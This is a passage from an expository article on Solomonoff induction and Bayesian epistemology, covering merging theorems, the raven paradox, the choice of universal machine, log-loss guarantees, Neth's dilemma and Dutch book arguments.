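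By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the reasoner's distribution Q merges strongly with the true distribution P if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. Absolute continuity means that Q gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under P.

Dominance guarantees absolute continuity, meaning that μ(A) is zero whenever M(A) is zero. The inequality M(x) ≥ wμ(x) holds for every finite string x, and string probabilities determine the probabilities of all other events, so M(A) ≥ wμ(A) for every event A. The theorem requires a measure, so M's missing probability must be treated here as the probability that the sequence ends. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that dominance still holds after this change.

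Agreement also extends to the infinite future, though the reason is less obvious. Dominance keeps the ratio μ(x)/M(x) below 1/w however long x gets. The martingale convergence theorem, a result about fair games, then implies that the ratio converges to a positive limit with μ-probability 1 as x gets longer. Once the ratio has almost converged, any likely continuation must multiply μ(x) and M(x) by almost the same factor, so the two measures give nearly the same conditional probability to any event, however remote.

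A predictor can merge weakly without merging strongly. Laplace's rule forecasts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2). If a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, the forecasts approach 2/3 by the law of large numbers, which is enough for weak merging. But the rule is equivalent to assuming that the coin's bias was drawn uniformly from all numbers between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw has probability zero of being exactly 2/3. So after any number of flips, the rule still gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 2/3, when the true probability is 1. M gives the 2/3 coin a positive weight from the start, so the probability M gives to that frequency approaches 1.

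### Confirming a universal law

"All ravens are black" is also a claim about an unlimited future, and a prior like Laplace's gives it probability zero for the same reason. Suppose an observer using Laplace's rule has seen 1,000 ravens, all black. The probability that the next k ravens are all black is 1001/(1001 + k). This is 0.999 for the next raven and about 0.5 for the next thousand, and it approaches zero as k grows. The law therefore has probability zero before any observations and after any finite number of them. The same holds for any prior that spreads belief continuously over the proportion of black ravens, because the law requires a proportion of exactly 1.

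One can repair the prior by hand. If half of the initial belief goes to the law that all ravens are black and half to the uniform prior, the law's probability after 1,000 black ravens is 1001/1002. But someone has to give positive prior probability to each law that might be true. M already does this for every law that a program can obey, as Rathmanner and Hutter stressed when they applied it to the ravens.

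Leike and Hutter encode each observation as one of four symbols: black raven, non-black raven, black non-raven, or non-black non-raven. The law H, that all ravens are black, is the set of sequences in which the symbol for a non-black raven never appears. M gives H a positive prior probability because some programs never print that symbol. If the true source never produces a non-black raven, strong merging implies that M(H | x) approaches 1 with probability 1. Observing a single non-black raven reduces M(H | x) to zero.

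Solomonoff induction approaches certainty extremely slowly. Leike and Hutter show that the remaining doubt after t observations is at least a constant times 2^(−m(t)), where m(t) is the smallest Kolmogorov complexity of any number from t upwards. This is because a program can copy the true sequence until some distant date and then print a non-black raven. A date such as the 10^(10^100)th observation has a very short description, so this program is fairly short. It has a small share of belief, which no observation before that date can reduce to zero. The doubt therefore shrinks more slowly than any computable function that approaches zero.

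### When a black raven counts against the law

The philosopher Jean Nicod held that observing an F that is a G should increase belief that all Fs are Gs. Carl Hempel drew a paradox from this. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". By Nicod's criterion, a green apple supports the second statement, so it should also support the claim that all ravens are black.

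Leike and Hutter showed that M does not satisfy Nicod's criterion, so the paradox does not arise for it. Their first example uses a prior concentrated on three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Are all ravens black? |
|---|---|---|
| Only non-black things that are not ravens | 1/2 | Yes |
| Only black ravens | 1/4 | Yes |
| One black raven, then only non-black ravens | Just under 1/4 | No |

The small remaining weight goes to an ordinary Solomonoff prior, which makes the whole mixture dominant, and the mixture is the prior of some universal machine. The law starts with a probability of at least 75%. A black raven as the first observation refutes the first hypothesis, which had provided most of the law's support. The other two hypotheses predicted a black raven equally well, so the law's probability falls to about one half.

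Leike and Hutter found a similar effect on every machine, not just the specially chosen one. At any step, they sort the programs that fit the data so far into five groups.

| | Predict the observed symbol | Predict another symbol | Print nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the law | C | A | E |
| Break the law later | D | B | – |

The observation lowers belief in the law exactly when D(A + E) > BC, where each letter is the total weight of its group. Programs that print nothing more count as consistent with the law because they never produce a counterexample, but the next observation rules them out.

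For example, under the toy prior from the previous section, a first observation of 0 lowers the probability of the law that no 1 ever appears. Here A = 0, B = 1/16, C = 3/8, D = 3/16 and E = 3/8, so D(A + E) = 9/128 is greater than BC = 3/128.

| Belief that no 1 ever appears | Before any data | After 0 | After 00 | After 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under M | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Under M_norm | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

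Belief under M falls at the first step because the observation eliminates the silent programs. Normalization has already removed their contribution, so belief under M_norm rises at every step.

Leike and Hutter proved that the same contrast holds in general. On every computable sequence that obeys the law, belief in the law under M falls infinitely often, even if every observation is a black raven. Under M_norm, it falls only finitely often on these sequences, though it can fall infinitely often on incomputable ones. Their method is inconclusive for randomly generated sequences, because the competing terms shrink at the same rate.

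They conclude that Nicod's criterion is wrong and that M is not at fault. Their main illustration, from the statistician I. J. Good, has two possible worlds. The first contains 100 black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. The second contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. Drawing a black raven at random from all the birds is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is strong evidence that a white raven exists. *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox* (2013) argues that with suitable background knowledge one can refute any rule of induction, not just Nicod's.

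Good's example is convincing against Nicod's criterion as a universal rule, but it is a weaker defence of the endless drops under M. In Good's case, the black raven carries information about which world one is in. In Leike and Hutter's proof for M, the repeated drops come from programs that stop producing output. These drops end once the prior is normalized. Anyone who regards the missing probability as a by-product of computability has reason to regard the drops the same way.

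### Rare events and the date of convergence

Convergence means that the difference between M's forecast and the true probability approaches zero, but M can still be wrong by a growing factor about rare events. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), and therefore has about a 45% chance of never producing a 1. After n − 1 zeros, M's forecast for a 1 is roughly proportional to 2^(−K(n)), which is at least a constant divided by n². M therefore exaggerates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n, although both probabilities approach zero. For the symbols that actually occur, the ratio of M's forecast to the true probability does converge to 1, with probability 1.

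The theorem also doesn't specify how many observations M needs before its forecasts are good. When one experiment is repeated independently, ordinary statistical estimates typically have an error of about 1/√n after n observations. Chernov and Hutter note that M's universality rules out useful statements of this kind about its error at a particular time.

Even for sequences without chance, no algorithm can calculate, for each K, a time after which M never again misses by more than 0.1 on any sequence with complexity at most K. Suppose one could. Take any program p of k bits, and consider the sequence that has a 0 for every step p runs and then 1s forever if p stops. Its complexity is at most k plus a constant. If p runs for a very long time and then stops, M will by then give another 0 a probability close to 1, so it will miss the first 1 by more than 0.1. Apart from programs that stop early,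 every k-bit program that ever stops would therefore have to do so before the time calculated for k plus the constant. Running each program until that time would then show whether it ever stops, which no algorithm can determine for all programs. On a sequence with complexity 100, M can make at most 100 predictions that give the true symbol a probability of one half or less, but the last of them may come extremely late.

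### Random sequences on which M fails

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability is zero. If a fair coin landed tails forever, the probability M assigns to tails would approach 1, although the true probability remained one half. This exception seems harmless because an endless run of tails does not look random. A natural conjecture was that M converges on every sequence that looks random.

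The standard definition, which Per Martin-Löf gave in 1966, calls a sequence random if it passes every test of randomness that an algorithm can carry out. Levin found that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c · μ(x) for every initial part x. The endless run of tails fails this condition for a fair coin, because M's probability for n tails does not shrink to zero as the coin's does. The sequences that satisfy the condition have total μ-probability 1.

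By the 1990s a standard textbook presented convergence on all Martin-Löf random sequences as a theorem. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) asked whether it was true. Hutter and Muchnik found an error in the published proof and showed that the claim fails for at least one universal semimeasure. In *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed that it fails for every universal mixture, so no choice of weights avoids the problem.

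Both papers use the same sequence, built for a fair coin. Its nth symbol is 0 if M gives the string so far, extended by 0, a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and 1 otherwise. M's probability for the first n symbols never exceeds 2⁻ⁿ. If the nth symbol is 0, the rule ensures this. If it is 1, the string before it had probability at most 2 · 2⁻ⁿ, and extending that string by 0 had probability more than 2⁻ⁿ, which leaves less than 2⁻ⁿ for extending it by 1. The sequence is therefore Martin-Löf random, with c = 1.

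Lattimore and Hutter first prove that M's two forecasts cannot both approach one half on this sequence:

1. Define a semimeasure ν that agrees with M on every string unless the string contains a 1 where the rule would have added a 0. ν gives all such strings probability zero. An algorithm can approximate ν from below, so ν is one of the hypotheses in M.
2. The constructed sequence never contains a forbidden 1, so ν and M give its initial parts the same probability. The weight of ν therefore never changes.
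3. Whenever the next symbol is 0, ν gives 1 no probability but does not increase its forecast for 0. ν therefore loses at least as much probability as M assigns to 1.
4. The fair coin also keeps at least its initial weight on this sequence, so M's forecast for 1 never falls below a fixed positive number.
5. A random sequence contains infinitely many zeros. At each of them M loses at least a fixed share of its probability through ν, so its two forecasts add up to less than 1 by a fixed amount.

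This argument alone leaves open the possibility that M's forecast for the symbol that actually occurs approaches one half, but a longer proof in the same paper rules that out. In a master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen (2025) extended Hutter and Muchnik's argument and one of Lattimore and Hutter's from the fair coin to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition.

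These failures are consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because a fair coin has probability zero of producing any of the sequences on which M fails. The known exceptions are also highly artificial. An algorithm could produce the sequence above if it were told which programs stop. Lattimore and Hutter cite a 2011 result by Kenshi Miyabe that every universal semimeasure converges on all 2-random sequences, which are those that pass randomness tests even when the tests can use this information. But because of the failures, "with probability 1" in the theorem cannot be replaced by "on every Martin-Löf random sequence".

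Hutter and Muchnik also constructed a predictor that does converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence. It averages only semimeasures that are nearly measures, and it is not universal. Nobody had found its rate of convergence when Lattimore and Hutter wrote. They also left open whether a dominant semimeasure that is not a mixture could be both universal and convergent on all these sequences.

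## How far the guarantees depend on the machine and on a computable truth

Solomonoff's theorem limits M's total error in terms of K(μ), the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities μ. That length depends on the choice of universal machine, and it exists only if some program computes μ. Critics have objected both to the dependence on the machine and to the assumption that such a program exists.

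### A machine that favours a strange hypothesis

Take any universal machine U and build a second machine V from it. If the first input bit is 1, V prints a thousand zeros and then ones forever. If the first bit is 0, V runs U on the remaining bits. V is universal, because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front. The strange sequence has a one-bit program on V and so has a prior weight of 1/2. For every non-empty string x,

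M_V(x) = ½ · s(x) + ½ · M_U(x)

where s(x) is 1 if the strange sequence begins with x and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a thousand zeros arrive, and the toy prior from earlier stands in for M_U. The toy prior gives a thousand zeros a probability of almost exactly 1/4, so M_V gives them about 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. The 1/2 comes from the strange sequence, so V's probability that the next symbol is a 1 is about (1/2)/(5/8) = 4/5. The toy prior's own probability for a 1 is practically zero.

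V becomes more extreme if it runs U only when the input begins with ten zeros and otherwise prints the strange sequence. Its forecast for a 1 is then at least 1023/1024, whatever U is. Whoever picks the machine can also make its early forecasts as close as they like to those of any computable measure ρ, by replacing the strange sequence with ρ and requiring enough zeros before V runs U. This works on every string that has positive probability under ρ, up to any length chosen in advance.

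Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle in 1955. Call an emerald "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are grue" implies that the next one will be blue. Solomonoff induction gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023), points out that on what he calls a "gruesome" universal machine, the program for "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than the one for "all emeralds are green".

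### What a bad machine costs

Defenders reply that a bad machine misleads a predictor only once. If the 1,001st symbol is another 0, it rules out the strange sequence, and from then on V's forecasts are identical to U's.

The one-time addition to the error bound can be very large, however. Let a third machine W run U only after reading m zeros. If W reads a 1 sooner, after i zeros, it prints i zeros and then ones forever. Suppose the true sequence is all zeros. After i zeros, the hypothesis that the ones start now has weight 2^(−(i+1)). W can print i zeros only if its input begins with at least i zeros, which has probability 2^(−i). The forecast for a 1 is therefore at least one half for each of the first m predictions, even if m is a million. This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem, because W's program for all zeros is then more than a million bits long. As Young notes, a poor enough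 choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large.

Sterkenburg stresses that it matters whether the machines or the data are chosen first. If two machines are fixed before any data arrive, and their priors never differ by more than a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, the difference averages less than 1% per symbol over 10,000 symbols, and the average keeps falling as more symbols arrive. But if the data are fixed first, one can find two machines whose probabilities for those data differ by any factor. Even with the machines fixed in advance, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. By the convergence theorem, every computable measure gives such sequences a total probability of zero.

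Another reply is that the machines people would choose have short translators between them. If a translator takes a thousand bits, changing machines adds at most 347 to the bound on the total squared error, which is little for a robot whose camera delivers billions of bits a second. But the translators between U and V are also short. V runs U's programs with one extra bit, and a program that makes U imitate V only has to describe the strange sequence and the rule for the first bit. A short translator therefore limits the total squared error but doesn't determine what to predict after a thousand zeros. Excluding V would require a definition of a "natural" machine, which Rathmanner and Hutter admitted nobody has.

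Rathmanner and Hutter also note that people draw on a lifetime of observations when they make predictions. They suggest giving the universal machine background knowledge as an extra input when measuring a hypothesis's complexity, so that hypotheses that share something with that knowledge become simpler. This should help with many practical problems, but not with Goodman's, because some universal machines would still have a shorter program for grue than for green when given the same knowledge. The problem is worse for AIXI, because a bad early forecast can lead it to take an action it cannot undo.

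### A guarantee that needs no true hypothesis

Realizability requires a program that computes the true probabilities, and nobody knows whether one exists. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not restricted to what is computable, as statisticians are. Sterkenburg builds on this contrast, arguing that forecasters can only use methods that a computer can run, so a predictor that does nearly as well as every computable method would be nearly as good as anything they could use, whatever generates the data. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had defended induction similarly, arguing that although nobody can prove it will succeed, it succeeds if any method can.

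Log loss, a score for comparing predictors, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the symbol that occurred. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 1/2, and 6.9 if it was 1/1000. By the chain rule, a predictor's total loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole string.

Let p be any predictor in M's class and K(p) the length of its shortest program. By dominance, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(p)) · p(x). Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

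total loss of M on x ≤ total loss of p on x + K(p) ln 2

As before, this bound omits the constant that depends on the choice of M. The argument doesn't use the true probabilities, so the bound holds for every string at every length, even if an opponent chooses each symbol after seeing M's forecast. Against a rival with a 100-bit program, M's total log loss is never more than 69.3 above the rival's. Over a million predictions, that averages less than 0.0001 per prediction.

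Rathmanner and Hutter apply the same idea to a coin whose chance of heads is an incomputable number, so the true measure is not among M's hypotheses. Laplace's rule is a short program, and M's total loss exceeds the rule's by at most the program's length in bits times ln 2. If n flips include h heads, Laplace's rule gives the sequence a probability of 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of ways to arrange h heads among n flips. No fixed chance of heads, computable or not, gives the sequence a probability above 1 divided by that number of arrangements. The total loss of Laplace's rule therefore exceeds that of the best fixed chance by at most ln(n + 1), or 13.8 for a million flips. If the rule takes 100 bits to program, M's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed chance by at most about 83.

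This guarantee is weaker than convergence in one respect, because a limit on total loss does not rule out large errors that become rarer and rarer. Sterkenburg notes that even if some predictor in the pool converges to the correct symbols on a sequence, the mixture may not. Suppose a rival gives the true symbol a probability of 1 − 1/t at each step t from the second onwards. Its forecasts approach certainty, and its total loss after n steps is exactly ln n. A second predictor could be certain and correct at every step except 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it gives the true symbol a probability of one half. Its total loss is also at most ln n, but its forecasts never converge.

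### Hypotheses as experts

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a way to interpret Bayesian updating when none of the hypotheses is true. The reasoner treats each hypothesis as an expert who issues forecasts, and the hypothesis's weight measures how much the reasoner trusts it. The reasoner still updates the weights by ordinary conditionalization, but a weight of 0.9 no longer means that the hypothesis is 90% likely to be true.

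The coin from the first section, which lands heads six times in ten, shows how this works. The reasoner has two experts and trusts them equally at first. One always gives heads a probability of 0.5, and the other always gives it 0.75. Suppose 600 of the first 1,000 flips are heads.

| Forecaster | Total log loss |
|---|---|
| Expert who says 0.5 | 693.1 |
| Expert who says 0.75 | 727.1 |
| Reasoner who mixes the two | 693.8 |
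| Someone who knows the chance is 0.6 | 673.0 |

The reasoner's loss never exceeds the better expert's by more than ln 2, or about 0.69, even though it doesn't know in advance which expert is better. But its loss is still about 21 higher than that of someone who knows the truth, and this gap tends to grow as the flips continue.

M's experts include every computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI, which uses the same kind of prior as M, does not depend on the assumption that the world is computable, only on the assumption that every rival method of prediction is. If no computable method predicts a sequence well, the guarantee still holds, but M may also predict it badly.

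### What goes wrong without a true hypothesis

A reasoner can have good log loss and still have bad beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant list several problems that can arise without realizability, the first of which is that the posterior may oscillate forever. Suppose a reasoner has two experts, one who gives heads a probability of 2/3 and one who gives it 1/3, while the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first expert and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, a lead of ten heads makes them 1,024 to 1 for the first expert, and a lead of ten tails makes them 1,024 to 1 for the second. A fair coin will almost surely produce both leads infinitely often, so the reasoner keeps swinging from near certainty in one expert to near certainty in the other.

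The same reasoner is also badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a probability of 2/3 happen about two thirds of the time. When this reasoner trusts the first expert, it gives heads a probability close to 2/3, but heads comes up only half the time.

Estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad even when log loss is small. If a forecaster gives a one in a million chance each day to a trillion-dollar payout that can never happen, this adds about 0.000001 a day to its log loss, but its estimate of the average daily payout is a million dollars too high. Demski and Garrabrant add that a reasoner may misjudge hidden variables and causal structure. Log loss scores only forecasts of what is observed, so a program could predict a patient's symptoms well but misidentify the disease, which a doctor needs to know to choose a treatment.

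M avoids the failure in the fair-coin example because the fair coin is one of its hypotheses. If the true process lies outside M's class, the log-loss bound alone does not rule out similar failures. Demski and Garrabrant worry less about an incomputable universe than about the size of the reasoner. A reasoner that is part of the world it studies is too small to hold an exact model of that world, so it may lack a true hypothesis even if the world is computable.

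### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg credits M's success to dominance rather than simplicity, and also argues that the advice to prefer simple hypotheses is empty until someone specifies how to measure simplicity. Any probability assignment corresponds to a code that gives more probable strings shorter descriptions. For example, a string of probability 1/8 gets about three bits. Every predictor therefore prefers continuations that are simple according to some code. V's predictor does too, since a thousand zeros followed by ones is about as simple as a sequence can be on V.

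Rathmanner and Hutter defend Occam's razor by attacking the no-free-lunch theorems, which state that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible data set is equally likely. They consider this assumption absurd, because it implies that after any number of black ravens, the next raven is as likely to be white as black. They argue that the world is full of structure and that every scientist relies on a preference for simplicity to exploit it. In their view, Solomonoff's method shows that general learning is possible if the environment has some structure, even if nobody specifies which kind.

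The no-free-lunch result applies to M if all strings are equally likely. M's probabilities for the strings of a given length add up to at most 1, so M can give 2²⁰ times the fair coin's probability to at most one string in 2²⁰, about one in a million. It can therefore beat the fair coin by 20 ln 2 or more in total log loss on at most that share of strings. M has a useful advantage only if the world tends to produce strings from that small minority.

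The mathematics shows that M learns quickly when the source has a short program on the chosen machine. Sterkenburg is right that it cannot establish whether such sources are common in the world. Rathmanner and Hutter have good grounds for saying that they are, but those grounds are past experience, and using past experience to justify induction is circular. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this objection themselves when they consider another researcher's version of the assumption.

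### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of Solomonoff induction usually answer the objection about machines by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the objection that M is incomputable by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both answers at once:

1. An approximation that people can use for forecasts must be a computable measure. It must be computable so that they can calculate its forecasts, and it must be a measure to avoid Dutch books.
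2. By Putnam's argument, every computable measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence.
3. Two approximations can have different blind spots, so one may give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out.
4. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then no longer guarantees that they will merge. By a theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, at least one of them gives positive probability to polarization, in which the largest gap between their probabilities approaches 1 as they see the same evidence.

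For example, suppose one measure is the fair coin and the other gives half its weight to the fair coin and half to "all zeros". If only zeros appear, the mixed measure's probability that no 1 will ever appear approaches one, while the fair coin's stays at zero. For this sequence, the predictions of two Solomonoff priors would converge, because both priors give "all zeros" a positive weight.

A defender might accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Neth replies that they would then all rule out the same computable sequence in advance, even though Solomonoff's prior was supposed to detect every computable pattern. A defender could instead say that one's real beliefs are those of the incomputable prior, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth grants that this would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that a person or a machine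 can hold an incomputable prior, since it seems that a physical system can represent and act on only a computable one. He thinks subjective Bayesians avoid the problem because they never expected everyone's priors to agree.

Sterkenburg endorsed the argument in 2026 and added a problem about when to stop calculating. Because no one can wait forever for M's forecast, a user needs a rule for when to act on the current estimate. If a program can follow the rule, the resulting predictor is computable and has a blind spot; otherwise, the approximation is no more usable than M.

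There are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, and Sterkenburg points out that for any computable method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make the method count as an approximation to one of them. Advice to approximate Solomonoff induction therefore amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible. Rathmanner and Hutter compare Solomonoff induction to quantum electrodynamics, which in principle predicts almost all of chemistry but is usually too hard to calculate, so chemists use approximations. The comparison is limited because chemists have one theory to approximate and can test their approximations against experiments.

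Neth's argument shows only that approximations can disagree forever. The log-loss guarantee also still holds in a limited form, because its proof works for any mixture, including computable ones. If a larger approximation includes a smaller one among its experts with weight w, its total loss on any sequence exceeds the smaller one's by at most ln(1/w). The smaller approximation also assigns probability 1 to the two eventually merging. Someone with more computing power can therefore improve on an existing predictor while risking only a bounded amount of extra loss, but two people who extend it in different ways are not guaranteed to reach the same beliefs.

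## Dutch books and why coherent bettors avoid them

Neth required a usable approximation to be a measure, so that nobody could Dutch-book a person who relied on it. The requirement rests on two theorems about betting. Prices that break the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book, and obeying the axioms prevents one if the number of bets is finite.

### Belief as a price

In *Truth and probability* (1931), written in 1926, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by the bets they will accept. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti based a theory of probability on the same idea, in a paper later reprinted in English as *Foresight* (1992).

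An agent's degree of belief in a claim A is the price at which it will either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and nothing otherwise. The agent must be ready to trade any number of these tickets at that price, in combination with bets on any other events (Leifer, 2014, *"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule*).

Suppose an agent prices the ticket on A at 0.60 and the ticket on not-A at 0.60. A bookmaker sells the agent one of each.

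| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Ticket on A pays | +1.00 | 0 |
| Ticket on not-A pays | 0 | +1.00 |
| Agent's net result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The bookmaker needs to know the agent's prices but nothing about A. If both prices were 0.40, the bookmaker would buy the two tickets from the agent for 0.80 and collect 1, and the agent would again lose 0.20.

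### Breaking an axiom

The probability axioms require that no probability is negative, that a statement certain to be true has probability 1, and that the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities when A and B cannot both be true. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a losing set of bets for each violation.

1. If the agent prices a ticket at −0.10, it will pay someone 0.10 to take the ticket away. The ticket can never bring the agent any money after that, so it loses at least 0.10.
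2. If the agent prices a ticket on a certain truth at t, and t is below 1, the bookmaker buys it for t and collects 1. If t is above 1, the bookmaker sells it for t and pays out 1. The agent loses the difference.
3. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the agent's prices are a for A, b for B and r for "A or B". If r is more than a + b, the bookmaker sells the agent the ticket on "A or B" and buys the other two. Whatever happens, the payouts cancel, and the agent has lost r − a − b. If r is less than a + b, the bookmaker reverses every trade.

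Skyrms, in *Coherence*, illustrates the third case with a horse race. A bookmaker puts a value of one ounce on a contract that pays a pound of gold if Stewball wins, one ounce on the same contract for Molly, and four ounces on a contract that pays the same if either horse wins. A customer can buy the two separate contracts, sell the bookmaker the joint one, and keep two ounces whichever horse wins. The bookmaker is the victim here because whoever posts the prices takes the risk.

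*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a geometric proof, which it credits to de Finetti, that covers all the axioms at once. The price of A is plotted on one axis and the price of not-A on the other. If A is true, the two tickets are worth (1, 0), and if it is false they are worth (0, 1). The coherent prices are the weighted averages of these two points, which form the line segment between them. The agent's prices, (0.6, 0.6), lie off the segment, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting that point from the agent's prices gives (0.1, 0.1), so the bookmaker should sell 0.1 of each ticket. The same method works in higher dimensions when there are more tickets. If the bookmaker sells the amounts given by the subtraction, counting a negative amount as a purchase, the agent loses at least the squared distance between its prices and the nearest coherent point in every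 possible case.

### The converse theorem

The first theorem doesn't rule out the possibility that everyone is open to a Dutch book, including agents who obey the axioms. Hájek compares an argument that stops there to the warning that people who break a certain rule will eventually die, which is true but gives no reason to obey the rule. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955, shows that if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices loses money in every possible case.

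The proof relies on expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by the agent's own probabilities. Let the agent buy a ticket on A for its price p. It gains 1 − p with probability p and loses p with probability 1 − p, so the expected value is

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

Selling the ticket reverses the signs, so the expected value is also zero. Because the probabilities obey the axioms, the expected value of a package of bets is the sum of the expected values of the separate bets, which is again zero. If the package lost money in every possible case, its expected value would be an average of negative numbers, with weights that add up to 1, and would therefore be negative. This contradicts the expected value of zero, so the package must at least break even in some case.

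For example, an agent with prices of 0.60 on A and 0.40 on not-A might trade x tickets on A and y tickets on not-A, where a negative number means selling. It gains 0.4(x − y) if A is true and −0.6(x − y) if A is false. Whatever the bookmaker chooses for x and y, these two numbers have opposite signs or are both zero.

The theorem excludes only sure losses. An agent that gives probability zero to something possible will give away a ticket that pays 1 if it happens, so the agent can lose 1 but never gain. Negri (2018), in *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability*, calls a set of bets that can lose but cannot win a weak Dutch book. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* claims that coherent agents avoid these too, but this is true only if they give every possible case a positive probability. Conditionalization conflicts with this requirement, because it gives probability zero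 to whatever the evidence rules out. Hájek doubts that weak Dutch books reveal any inconsistency, since the agent can reply that it is certain the losing case will not occur.

### Bets at different times

Solomonoff's predictor changes its prices with every symbol, and a bookmaker could trade both before and after a change. De Finetti took a first step by considering conditional bets. A conditional ticket on A given E pays 1 if both are true, and the seller refunds its price p if E is false. It is equivalent to an ordinary ticket on "A and E" together with p tickets on not-E, so a coherent price must satisfy

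p = P(A and E) + p · P(not E)

Solving for p gives P(A and E)/P(E), the usual conditional probability. But as Skyrms notes, following the philosopher Ian Hacking, this only governs prices that the agent posts before learning whether E is true. The agent could still charge a different price afterwards.

The philosopher David Lewis found a way to exploit such an agent. In *Why conditionalize?* (2010), he recalls that he wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout, believing it was already well known. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with full credit to Lewis.

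Suppose P(E) is 0.5 and P(A | E) is 0.8, but the agent announces that if it learns E it will price A at 0.6. The bookmaker first sells it three tickets:

- one that pays 1 if A and E are both true, for 0.40;
- one that pays 0.80 if E is false, for 0.40;
- one that pays 0.20 if E is true, for 0.10.

If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker then buys a ticket on A from the agent at the new price of 0.60.

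| | E is false | E and A are true | E is true, A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the three tickets | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| First ticket pays | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Second ticket pays | +0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Third ticket pays | 0 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Agent sells a ticket on A | no sale | +0.60 − 1.00 | +0.60 |
| Agent's net result | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The first two tickets make up a conditional bet on A, which the agent buys for 0.80 and sells back for 0.60. The third ticket spreads the loss so that the agent also loses if E is false. In general, the agent loses the difference between P(A | E) and its planned price, multiplied by P(E). If the planned price is above P(A | E), the bookmaker reverses the trades. The reasoner in the first section, who is unsure whether a coin is fair or bent, forecasts heads at 0.625 and should move to 0.65 after one head. If it planned to stay at 0.625,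 it would lose 0.025 × 0.625, or about 0.016, on each set of tickets.

A converse protects agents that conditionalize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits it to a 1987 paper by Skyrms. For a finite number of bets, the reason is again expected value. Suppose the agent will buy a ticket on A for P(A | E) if it learns E. Write c for that price. By the agent's present probabilities, the expected value of the future purchase is

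P(E) · [c(1 − c) − (1 − c)c] = 0

Every bet the agent makes, now or later, therefore has an expected value of zero today, and so does any finite strategy the bookmaker builds from these bets. Hájek points out that the converse theorem rules out a Dutch book only for an agent whose prices also obey the probability axioms at each moment. An agent that priced A and not-A at 0.60 each would still lose, however it updated.

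Lewis's strategy depends on the agent having planned how it will react to E. Bas van Fraassen objected that without such a plan, the bookmaker cannot work out which tickets to sell. Hájek replies that a bookmaker could still choose the right ones by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the argument supports only a weaker rule, against committing in advance to a way of updating other than conditioning. That is enough for a predictor defined by a formula, because the formula fixes in advance how it will update.

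The strategy also assumes that the agent becomes certain of E and that E is true. But in Richard Jeffrey's example, an agent who glimpses a cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green without becoming certain. Jeffrey's rule keeps the probabilities conditional on each colour fixed and averages them, weighted by the new probabilities of the colours. Brad Armendt and Skyrms proved similar betting theorems for this rule. *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization* (2022) extends Lewis's theorem to cases in which the proposition the agent updates on may be false.

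Even a sure loss over time does not always indicate bad reasoning. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a man who has taken a drug that will convince him, an hour from now, that he can fly. Today he would sell for 0.01 a ticket that pays out if he can fly, and in an hour he would buy it back for 0.99. A bookmaker can take 0.98 from him, but his present belief is sensible, and he would be foolish to change it to match the belief he expects to have.

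### Infinitely many bets

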